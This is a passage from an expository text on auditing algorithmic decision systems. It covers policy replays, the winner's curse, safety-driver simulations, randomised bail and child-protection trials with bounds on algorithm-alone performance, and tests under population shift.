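A bail replay keeps the number of people in jail within the range the city has experienced, but some replays go far outside the range of their data. Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, studied 302,626 Germans on means-tested benefits, most of them long-term unemployed. Caseworkers could send them to job-search training, to a course on overcoming obstacles to work, or to a private placement service that looked for vacancies on their behalf. Most people got none of these.

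The study used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how each person would fare under each option, based on the results of similar people who took that option. It then reassigned a random sample of 10,000 people among the options in various ways and added up their predicted days in regular employment over three years.

| Allocation | Share in placement services | Predicted days in work |
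|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 4.0% | 171.3 |
| Random, with similar programme sizes | 3.8% | 171.3 |
| Best predicted option for everyone | 66.9% | 222.4 |
| Change only where the gain is statistically clear | 51.0% | 208.6 |
| Best allocation at existing programme sizes | 4.0% | 178.2 |
| Simple rule with up to 16 groups | 3.7% | 174.4 |

With no limits, the software would add 51 days of work per person and leave almost nobody without a programme. The study's averages for men and women imply that sending everyone to placement services would produce about 210 days of work per person, which accounts for roughly 39 of the 51 added days. Matching people to the programme that suits them adds only about 12. The scenario would mainly expand one programme, about seventeenfold. In reality the expansion would be larger still, since the study included only a fifth of the people who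 joined no programme.

Data from a mixed allocation can support part of such a replay. Over 12,000 people in the study used placement services, and they varied enough for the researchers to estimate who gained most at the programme's existing size. But the data contain no information about how the service would work if two-thirds of the long-term unemployed were enrolled. Goller and colleagues assume that one person's place in a programme does not affect anyone else's chances because the programmes are small compared with the labour force, a justification that does not apply to the unrestricted scenario.

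The likely problem is competition for the same jobs. If a placement service gets one client an interview by moving them ahead of another unemployed person, the client gains and total employment stays the same. A small programme can therefore look very effective, but its effect shrinks once most of the competitors are clients too. The study's finding that women benefited more from placement services in districts with low unemployment is consistent with this, and Goller and colleagues link it to the availability of vacancies. Private agencies would also have to hire many new staff, who might be less capable than the existing ones. The researchers had no data on costs and acknowledge that job centres could not send everyone.

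The allocation at existing programme sizes is much more credible, and it gains about 7 days, or 4 percent. A simple rule that caseworkers could follow by hand gains about 3 days, but even this rule strongly favours people in western Germany and in places with good labour markets.

The table also seems to show that caseworkers do no better than chance, though this conclusion depends on the assumption that they knew nothing relevant beyond the data. If they had sent people to placement services because of some promising quality that the records omit, the forest's estimate of the programme's effect would also reflect the caseworkers' skill at selecting people. Goller and colleagues checked for this by testing whether future participants had been working more before they joined. They found no clear difference for the three programmes. For a fourth, which placed people inside companies, men who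 later joined had worked about 15 days more in a single year than men who joined no programme. The researchers dropped this programme because they suspected that companies were picking promising candidates themselves.

Similar replays elsewhere produce very different results, even with programme sizes held fixed. In Flanders, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2020), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, predicted that reassignment would raise time in employment by nearly 20 percent over 30 months. In Switzerland, Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2025), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, found no improvement, though they predicted a gain of up to half a month of employment in the third year from expanding a temporary wage subsidy. About a quarter of the unemployed people in their data already received that subsidy, so a moderate expansion would be a much smaller change from existing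 practice than the German one. All three studies used the same kind of causal forest, so the differences probably stem more from the countries, programmes and samples than from the basic method.

Cockx and colleagues also mention a concern about overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. The German estimates give some reason for this concern. Among men, the predicted benefit of placement services varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 22 days, while the average standard error of an individual prediction was 25 days. Software that gives each man the option with the highest predicted benefit will sometimes choose an option only because its benefit was overestimated.

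### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. Suppose that a refugee has a true 30 percent chance of finding work in each of ten places. A model estimates each chance with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Some estimates come out at 25 percent and others at 34, and the software picks the highest. On average, the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best estimate is about

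30 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 38 percent.

The refugee still has a 30 percent chance of work. If the auditor scores the replay with the model's own estimates, the software appears to raise employment by about a quarter even though it has had no effect. With 43 places to choose from, the best estimate would be about 41 percent. Limits on how many people each place can take would reduce this overestimate, since not everyone could go to the place with their highest estimate.

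Refugee placement has become the main test case. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues replayed past placements in the United States and Switzerland. Stanford's *An AI Solution for Refugee Resettlement* likens the exercise to backtesting an investment strategy. The researchers trained the American model on more than 30,000 placements and then used it to choose locations for refugees who arrived later. They projected that the median refugee would be more than twice as likely to find a job within 90 days. They scored the new placements using predictions from the same model that had chosen them.

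In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin tested that way of scoring on simulated refugees. They matched the refugees' ages, education, nationalities and locations to the American data, but made some people more employable everywhere and some places better for everyone. No person was especially suited to any place. Since every place was full, moving one refugee to a better town meant moving another out, so no reassignment could raise total employment. They trained models on 33,000 of these refugees, placed 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. With the type of model used in the 2018 study, the replay still showed gains of around 60 percent. It also showed false gains with two other types of model.

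One remedy is to choose placements with one model and score them with another built on separate data. This would work in the example of ten places, because the second model's random errors would be unrelated to the first's. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when both models have the same error, using a small example: there are two towns, A and B, and the agency has sent almost everyone to B. Each refugee has a score *x*, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their true outcome is *bx* in either town, where *b* is positive, so the choice of town makes no difference.

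There is too little data from A to show whether *x* matters everywhere or only in B. Standard techniques for keeping a model stable therefore lead it to predict *bx*/2 in A, halfway between the two possibilities, and *bx* in B. For a refugee with a negative score, *bx*/2 is the higher number, so the software sends them to A, with a predicted improvement of |*bx*|/2. Averaged over everyone, this false gain is *b*/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2*b*. A second model built on new data from the same agency would make the same error and appear to confirm the gain. Both models would also pass an ordinary accuracy test, since almost everyone in the test data lives in B.

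Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to design a decision rule and then estimated its benefit from past records. In 53 of them, a model's predictions supplied the missing outcomes, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the rule and to score it. Twenty-five papers defended the practice by citing the model's accuracy, but accuracy does not remove the problem.

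### The dispute over refugee placement

The simulation shows that a replay can show a large gain when there is none. As Bastani and colleagues say, it does not show that this happened in the 2018 study. To find out, an auditor needs a score that does not depend on the model. The auditor could look only at refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, since their real outcomes are on record. People in places the agency seldom used get more weight, because few such matches exist. If 2 percent of refugees went to a town, each match there counts as 50 people.

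This method avoids the winner's curse if the original placements were effectively random and the auditor knows the odds of each placement, but its estimates are imprecise. With 43 places of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have been sent to the place the algorithm chose, so a few who found work by luck could change the result. A compromise is to start with the model's predictions and correct them using its errors on the cases where the two matched.

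*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) replies to the criticism using both methods. Three of its authors were among the seven who wrote the 2018 study. It reanalyses the original American placements, then repeats the exercise with a different type of model on all placements from 2016. The table gives the estimated rise in the employment rate in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The actual rate was about 34 percent in both sets of data.

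| Scoring method | Original 2018 replay | New replay of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Matching cases only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Predictions corrected by matching cases | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original estimates were not too optimistic. They suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average and so underestimated how much the right place matters. In the other versions they tried, every central estimate was positive and most intervals excluded zero.

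This is reasonable evidence that better placement would help American refugees, but weaker evidence of how much. An interval from −0.4 to 28.8 points includes both no gain and a gain twice as large as the original estimate. The versions also reuse the same refugees, so they don't confirm the result independently. Bastani and colleagues describe this as typical of a medium amount of data, which is enough to build a model that looks accurate but too little to check the predicted gains.

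Both sides also assume that one refugee's placement does not affect another's job prospects. This may fail if the software sends many people with the same skills to one town. The result also depends on the aim. In *Location matching on shaky grounds*, Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) found that the gains from algorithmic matching changed substantially when they prioritized social integration instead of employment.

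### Simulating what a safety driver prevented

Like the bail researchers, developers of automated cars cannot observe the outcome they need. During testing, a safety driver takes over when something looks dangerous, so no one sees whether the car would have crashed. Developers can use the car's sensor recordings to reconstruct the scene and simulate the next few seconds with the software still in control.

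Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published results from this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), covering 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts with vehicles, people or objects, including very minor ones. From simulations, Waymo predicted another 29 contacts if the driver had not taken over. The total was 47 contacts, or 7.7 per million miles, compared with 3 per million for the actual contacts alone. Counting only actual contacts would therefore have missed more than half of those Waymo expected from the software on its own.

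Eight of the 47 contacts set off an airbag or would have. Waymo expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and it attributed nearly all the contacts at least partly to mistakes by other road users.

A driving simulation has an advantage over a bail replay because physics limits what a car can do in the next two seconds. Other people's reactions are harder to predict. When a robotaxi pulls out, a nearby human driver may brake, swerve or fail to notice, and the simulation's designers have to assume one of these. If they assume that others react quickly, the simulation will miss some collisions. The method also starts from takeovers, so it provides little evidence about the situations a car would get into over a longer journey without a driver.

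Waymo later removed the safety drivers, a step that never follows most replays. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driverless trips up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

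These results agree with the broad conclusion of 2020, that the software could drive without a person ready to intervene and cause few serious injuries. They do not show that the 29 simulated contacts were accurate, because the later cars ran newer software in more cities, and the 2025 comparison counts injuries and airbag deployments, while the earlier one counted every contact. Serious crashes are also too rare for 6.1 million miles to have established their rate, whatever the simulations predicted. A direct check would compare the contacts Waymo predicted for one version of the software with the contacts that version had on the same roads without human drivers.

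## Randomised trials and bounds on what the system would do alone

An auditor could avoid most of the guesswork in a replay by letting the system decide a random sample of cases while people decide the rest. Researchers can seldom run such a trial where the stakes are high, but they can often randomise whether the human decision-maker sees the system's advice. Researchers used trials of this second kind in a Wisconsin bail court and a Colorado child-protection agency to calculate bounds on how the software would have performed alone.

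### Why trials rarely let the system decide

The law is often the first obstacle, and it prevented the agency that Grimon and Mills studied from letting the score decide. Workers there must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and should not investigate a family with a long record if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as state law defines it. Another obstacle was that the tool produced a risk score rather than a recommendation.

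It is also hard to justify leaving someone's liberty or safety to untested software for the sake of an experiment. Kosuke Imai, one of the researchers behind the Wisconsin trial, gave a related reason in a 2025 talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, suggesting that people may want to hold a person rather than a system accountable, even where human decisions are not the best available.

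Other experiments include an AI-alone condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reviewed experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. That average is weak evidence about a particular court or agency.

A trial that varies only the advice measures how people respond to it, which can differ greatly from the effect of delegation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, and their decisions hardly depended on which model produced the score. If the college had delegated admissions to a model, an applicant whom the two models rated differently could have been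 accepted by one and rejected by the other.

### The Dane County bail trial

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 first arrests from a trial in which the judge saw a risk assessment in about half the cases. The assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations into a recommendation, called "the score" below. The researchers could calculate the score for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

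The table shows the 943 cases that the judge decided without the score. "Release" means a signature bond.

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510, behaviour known | 195, behaviour known |
| Judge set cash bail | 89, behaviour on release unknown | 149, behaviour on release unknown |

The researchers count a release as an error if the person then misbehaves, and cash bail as an error if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. In the 659 cases where the judge and the score agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so any difference in their error rates comes from the 284 cases where they disagreed.

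In 195 of these cases, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the records show whether that person missed court. Suppose 40 of the 195 did (an invented figure). The judge was wrong about those 40 and the score was wrong about the other 155, so the score made 115 more errors than the judge.

In the remaining 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the score recommended release. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have returned to court, the judge was wrong about all of them, and the score's overall disadvantage falls to its lower bound of 26 extra errors, or about 3 percentage points. If all 89 would have missed court, the score was wrong about all of them, and its disadvantage rises to its upper bound of 204 extra errors, or about 22 percentage points.

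More generally, let *m* be the number of the 195 who misbehaved and *u* the number of the 89 who would have done so. The score makes

(195 − 2*m*) − (89 − 2*u*) = 106 − 2*m* + 2*u*

more errors than the judge. Since *u* cannot be negative, the score must do worse in this sample if *m* is below 53, or about 27 percent of the 195. Across the whole trial, 18 percent of people missed court, 25 percent were involved in new criminal activity and 5 percent in new violent criminal activity. The rates among the 195 may be higher, because the score considered them risky, but an outcome as rare as violent crime leaves the score little chance of matching the judge.

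The bounds also differ by type of error. In the example, following the score alone would lead to between 66 and 155 more unnecessary cash bails than the judge's decisions. The number of released people who missed court could be from 40 lower to 49 higher. The data can therefore show that the score is harsher without showing whether it prevents more missed court dates.

### How the other group narrows the bounds

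In the other 948 cases, the judge saw the score. The score recommended release for 613 people, of whom the judge released 543 and set cash bail for 70. The assignment was random, so both groups should contain similar people. The arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen the score, so showing it to the judge should have affected their behaviour only through the judge's decision. So if the court had released everyone for whom the score recommended release, about the same share of them should have misbehaved in each group.

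Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 of the 510 people released in the group without the score missed court. If all 599 had been released, between 80 and 169 would have missed court, depending on the 89 unknown cases. That is a rate of 13.4 to 28.2 percent. Suppose also that 90 of the 543 people released in the group with the score missed court. With 70 unknown cases, the rate there is between 14.7 and 26.1 percent. Only a rate in this narrower range is possible in both groups.

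Under the narrower range, between 88 and 156 of the 599 people would have missed court. Since 80 are already known, between 8 and 76 of the 89 unknown cases would have missed court. This narrows the score's disadvantage from between 26 and 204 errors to between 42 and 178. The researchers made such comparisons among people with similar characteristics, which can narrow the bounds further. They then added confidence intervals, because two random groups always differ a little by chance.

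Apart from this chance variation, comparing the two groups also shows whether the advice helped the judge. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released, so if the judge releases more of them after seeing the score, unnecessary cash bails must fall by the same amount. The judge agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the decisions were not significantly more accurate.

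### What the score and a language model would have done

The score alone would have set substantially more unnecessary cash bails than the judge. This held for all three outcomes and in every subgroup, although the results for missed court dates and new crimes were not statistically significant among white or female arrestees. The pattern was particularly strong for non-white arrestees. The score and the judge generally did not differ significantly in how many people they would have released who then misbehaved. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

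Whether the judge is preferable to the score depends on how bad each error is. The data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the data give no clear answer for someone who considers a release followed by a violent crime more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary bail, as many people probably do. None of the ratios tested, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the score.

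The score's harshness comes partly from the formula that turns risks into recommendations. The formula recommended cash bail for 344 of the 943 people, or 36 percent, while the judge set it for 238, or 25 percent. Unlike the New York bail study, this comparison does not hold the release rate equal. The result is good evidence against letting the existing formula decide, but weaker evidence that the underlying risk scores are worse than the judge at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people.

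The same method works for software that was not part of the trial, as long as researchers can run it on the recorded cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* tests Llama 3, a language model from Meta. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, described the risks of release and unnecessary jailing, and gave it the same facts about each person that the score uses. Llama 3's decisions were also harsher than the judge's and included substantially more unnecessary cash bails. The researchers again generally found no significant difference in mistaken releases.

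This result comes from one prompt and a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of what current language models could do. A researcher could give the same cases to a newer model and calculate bounds for it without another trial.

The researchers also looked for a simple rule, based on the risk scores, for delegating only some cases. The rule would follow the recommendation only where this reduced errors under the worst assumption about missing outcomes. For new crimes, it followed the recommendation only for people flagged for violence who also had fairly high scores on the other two risks. The guaranteed gain in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points, so the data give little support even to partial delegation.

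### The child-protection trial

The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Small teams of workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care. Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, using an index that combines six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including those for injuries, substance exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented.

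Access to the score reduced the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, although the evidence for that result was weaker. Workers did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. They seem to have used the score to make better sense of the rest of the case. Children might therefore have benefited more, or less, if the agency had just followed the score.

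Grimon and Mills took the children whose teams had not seen the algorithm's score and ranked them by that score. They assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30 percent for investigation, because the workers investigated about that share. Each child then falls into one of four groups.

| | Algorithm investigates | Algorithm does not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Observed harm | Observed harm, assuming that the child would have been no worse off |
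| Workers did not investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit | Observed harm |

When the workers and the algorithm agree, the records already contain the relevant outcome. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, the researchers estimate harm as

max(*y* − *R*, *H*).

Here *y* is the harm the child actually suffered, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. If *H* is −0.3 and *R* is 0.5, a child with a harm index of 1.2 would improve to 0.7, but a child at −0.1 would improve only to −0.3. More than half the children in the trial had no hospital visit after their referral. They were already at the minimum, so under the formula the algorithm gains nothing by investigating them.

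Nobody knows the true value of *R*, so Grimon and Mills tried a range. For any benefit they considered realistic, up to one standard deviation, children did better when workers had the score than in the best case for the algorithm alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. With larger benefits, outcomes were about the same in both cases. For comparison, children who went to foster care during the trial had a harm index about half a standard deviation higher than the others.

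Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The harm estimates by themselves support a more cautious conclusion, that the algorithm did not beat these workers even under assumptions generous to it. If the two tied under those assumptions, the algorithm would do worse under less generous ones.

They also tested a smaller step towards delegation, a rule requiring the agency to investigate every child with a very high score. Without access to the score, workers had left some children with a score of 20 uninvestigated, and those children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With access, the figure for such children was only 0.1, so workers with access to the score had already achieved most of what a mandatory rule could have gained. This comparison uses observed outcomes, so it does not depend on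 a guess about *R*, but it covers few children and the improvement was only marginally significant.

The effect on who gets investigated is easier to estimate, because the researchers can count the children in the top 30 percent. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without it. The extra investigations did not appear to bring a greater reduction in harm. When workers had the score, the gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and income were all smaller than under the algorithm alone, though some of the differences were imprecisely estimated. The figures for Black children are especially uncertain, because only about 4 percent of the children in the sample were Black.

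### Why a favourable test can tell more

These calculations use assumptions that favour the algorithm. The lower end of the Dane County bounds assumes that as many of the people with unknown outcomes as the data allow would have behaved well on release. If the score still makes more errors than the judge under this assumption, it would also do so under any other assumption about those people that fits the data.

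A hostile test assumes the opposite, that all 89 people would have missed court, and even an excellent algorithm can fail it. If an algorithm agreed with the judge in every other case and released these 89 because it correctly predicted that they would return to court, it would make 89 fewer errors than the judge. Under the test's assumption, it would appear to make 89 more. Failing the test would reveal nothing about the algorithm, because the assumption determines the result.

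If an algorithm beats the judge even under unfavourable assumptions, that is strong evidence in its favour. If it wins only under favourable assumptions, it may or may not be better. When the bounds allow the algorithm to be either better or worse than the judge, an auditor can make the same software look safe or dangerous by publishing only one end of the range.

The child-protection calculation is especially generous to the algorithm because it assumes that investigations help the children the algorithm adds, but that the children it drops lose nothing. In the trial, workers' choices had almost no relationship to the score, so if 300 of 1,000 children were investigated, the workers and the algorithm would agree on only about 90, and the algorithm would replace the other 210. If each investigation reduced harm by 0.5 standard deviations, investigating the 210 added children could lower average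 harm by up to about 0.1 standard deviations. The gain would disappear if the 210 dropped children lost the same benefit.

Although this calculation is generous, it does not give a strict limit. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and a child harmed by an investigation would have been better off without it. They also assume that an investigation reduces harm by the same amount for every child, until harm reaches its minimum. The Dane County bounds need no such assumption about the effect of the decision, because they depend only on how a person would have behaved if released.

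A favourable test must also be one that a good system could pass. To check this, Grimon and Mills imagined an "oracle" that investigates the 30 percent of children who later suffered the most harm. If an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, the oracle beat the workers who had the score, under the same generous assumption about dropped children. No real system could have such foresight, but the result shows that the workers had not reached the limit of what 300 investigations per 1,000 children could achieve.

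### What the bounds leave out

Each trial tested a fixed tool in one place. The child-protection score did not use the caller's allegation. An agency that wanted full delegation would presumably build a tool that used the allegation and estimated how much an investigation would help. The generous assumptions fill in missing outcomes, but they do not supply information the tool lacks or correct a badly chosen threshold.

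The Dane County analysis covers only about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. It also simplifies the effects of bail, since some people pay cash bail and go free, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked for them. The analysis leaves out other conditions the judge could impose, such as drug testing. It also does not examine whether cash bail would have prevented misbehaviour, so it counts cash bail as correct even for someone who would have misbehaved despite it.

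*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that a trial's design can affect how people respond to the advice they are given. The Dane County trial had only one judge, who saw the score in even-numbered cases. Someone who sees a score in every other case may ignore it to stay consistent, or may start to guess it when it is absent. They may also respond less if the software raises too many alarms or makes visible mistakes. In the paper's simulations, which were based on the trial's data, changing such features of the design changed the estimated effect of the advice.

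When the same judge decides cases with and without the score, the baselines are affected more than the estimate of what the score would have done alone, since the score's recommendation does not depend on the judge's habits. A judge who has learned to make the decisions the score would recommend no longer shows how a judge would decide without one, and a judge who sees it half the time may not show how a court would use it every day. In Colorado, the same pool of workers also handled cases with and without the score. Grimon and Mills found no sign that this affected the comparison group, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

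The bounds widen when a system would release many people whom the judge jailed, so a trial can reveal less about a very lenient algorithm than about a harsh one. For the Dane County score, the 89 unknown cases create a range of about 19 percentage points before the other group narrows it. For an algorithm that released everyone, all 238 cases with cash bail would be unknown, and the range would be about 50 points.

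### New methods in 2026

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) presents a way to look for a better algorithm without first settling how people whose outcomes are missing would have behaved. It considers accuracy for each of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, and the gap between the shares of each group that receive a given decision. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no alternative can improve one of these measures without making another worse. Similarly, US employment law can prohibit a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

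Missing outcomes make it harder, but not always impossible, to tell whether a better alternative exists. Suppose a court has records of 100 people with the same characteristics. Judges released 90, of whom 80 returned to court, and jailed the other 10. An algorithm that jails all 100 is wrong at least 80 times, while one that releases them all is wrong at most 20 times, even if all 10 jailed people would have missed court. Releasing people with these characteristics is therefore more accurate, whatever the missing outcomes are.

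Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole algorithms and add the condition on fairness. They check whether any pattern of missing outcomes that fits the data could put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none could, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. An auditor has to use the same pattern when judging both algorithms. Otherwise, they could assume that the jailed people were dangerous when testing one and harmless when testing the other.

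They also offer a version that gives one estimate instead of a range. Like the New York study's headline figures, it assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike whether or not anyone observed their outcome. The researchers have not yet applied either version to real data, so it is unclear how often the one that gives a range will find a better algorithm in practice.

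Developers often change a model after its trial. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use the old trial to calculate bounds on outcomes when people work with the new model. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that people trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions do more good and its mistakes do more harm. For example, a radiologist may follow a usually reliable model even when it suggests the wrong diagnosis.

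An old trial can sometimes show that these assumptions are false. If it included two models, and patients for whom the first was right and the second wrong did better with the second, then correct predictions did not always help. Passing this check does not prove the assumption, which might still fail for a new model. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues showed that their assumptions can produce narrower bounds than earlier methods. Their method works best when researchers eventually learn the right answer for every case, which is more realistic for diagnosis than for bail.

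The method concerns assisted decisions, where a new model is hard to assess because nobody knows how people will respond to it. This problem doesn't arise under full delegation because no one reviews the model's decisions. An auditor could run an updated bail model on the Dane County cases and calculate new bounds directly, although the bounds would be wide if the model released many of the people for whom the judge had set cash bail.

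## Changing the population the system meets

Replays and trials test a system on the people who came before one court or agency. An office that lets software make every decision will probably keep using it as its claimants change. Auditors can test how the software handles such changes by altering the cases while still letting it decide all of them. These tests examine distributional assumptions, which are assumptions about what kinds of cases will arrive and how often.

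In a hypothetical housing-benefit office, software decides every claim. Salaried people file 80 percent of claims, and the software decides 5 percent of these wrongly. Self-employed people file 15 percent, and it decides 10 percent of these wrongly. People who live on a series of short jobs file the remaining 5 percent, and it decides 40 percent of these wrongly. Overall, 7.5 percent of its decisions are wrong.

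### Three kinds of change

The mix of cases can change while each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a factory closes and people with short jobs now file 25 percent of claims, while the shares of the other two groups shrink in proportion. The software's error rate rises to about 14 percent. An auditor can calculate this from existing records by giving more weight to past claims from the growing group. This works only if the records contain enough of those claims and the error rate within each group stays the same. If some outcomes are unknown because of past decisions, the auditor can calculate only a range for the error rate.

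The link between features and outcomes can also change. If the government raises the income limit, some claimants who used to be ineligible will qualify with the same payslips, but software that learned the old limit will refuse them. Because the government has published the new rule, the auditor can test this change by using the rule to relabel old claims. But often nobody knows the new link in advance. For example, if fraudsters learn to copy honest claimants' paperwork, the auditor cannot use last year's records to measure how well the software will distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones.

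Biased records cause a similar problem. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older theory. If people are missing from the records only because of features that the records contain, such as age, reweighting can correct the bias. If who is missing depends on the outcome, or on how the outcome relates to the features, nobody can recover the true relationship between the features and the outcome from the records alone.

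Researchers can still impose a change they choose. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues did this with 200 datasets, selecting training examples that strengthened, weakened or reversed a feature's relationship with the outcome. They then tested the resulting models on the original population. They produced about 15,500 altered training sets but discarded any that lowered a model's score by less than 0.1, on scales where a perfect score is 1. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to compare models under harmful changes, but not to estimate how often changes of this kind do harm.

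Finally, the software may meet cases unlike any in the data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give the example that records only from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Reweighting old cases cannot help, so the auditor has to collect or invent new ones, and someone has to work out the right decision for each.

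### The worst-case subgroup

An auditor who expects the population mix to change, but does not know how, can look for the group on which the software performs worst. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure the highest average error over any group that makes up at least a share *a* of the population. The auditor does not have to name the group beforehand, and it can combine features such as age, region and income in ways the auditor might not think to check.

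The table shows the measure for the housing office.

| Share of claims | Who is in the worst group | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone | 7.5% |
| Worst fifth | Everyone with short jobs and all the self-employed | 17.5% |
| Worst tenth | Everyone with short jobs and a third of the self-employed | 25% |
| Worst twentieth | Everyone with short jobs | 40% |

The general formula is

W(*a*) = the minimum over *c* of { *c* + E[max(*e* − *c*, 0)] / *a* }.

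Here *e* is the error rate for each person's kind of case, E is the average over the whole population, and *c* is a cut-off. The minimum occurs when *c* equals the error rate at the edge of the worst group. For the worst tenth, that edge falls among the self-employed, so *c* is 10 percent. Only people with short jobs, 5 percent of claimants, have an error rate above *c*, and theirs is 30 points higher. The formula gives 10 + (0.05 × 30) / 0.1 = 25 percent. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk and use it for the average loss in the worst share of outcomes.

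The result depends on which features the auditor allows to define a group. If the auditor could sort claims by whether the software got them wrong, the worst 7.5 percent would have an error rate of 100 percent. Any software with the same average error rate would get the same result, so the result would be useless. The auditor should choose features that could distinguish a future population from the present one, such as region or type of work.

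Real records show whether the software got each claim right, but not the error rate for that kind of claim. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore train a second model to predict errors from the chosen features. They select the cases with the highest predicted error, then use the errors that actually occurred to correct the estimated error rate. Estimating the error rate of a small group takes a lot of data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the second model may also underestimate the error rate of a rare group with many errors, which makes the worst case look too mild.

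A model can be accurate on average and still do badly for some people. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,788 patients. The models had similar average errors, but for the 5 percent of patients on whom they did worst, the measure of error was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even in small groups.

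Subbaswamy and colleagues checked a worst-case estimate of their software's accuracy against results from a second hospital. The software diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. The estimate allowed only doctors' ordering of a lab test to vary and held patients' demographics and true diagnoses fixed. The first hospital ordered the test for 11 percent of patients and the second for 23 percent. Among groups in the first hospital's records with a 23 percent testing rate, the one for which the software was least accurate contained 39 percent of patients. The software's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that group. The result is encouraging, but the check used only one other hospital, and Li, Namkoong and Xia dispute the mathematical proof behind the estimate and its margin of error.

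### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Developers can train several models that score equally well on a test set but behave differently on new kinds of cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce such models. The data and the test do not determine which of these models the developer gets, so the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

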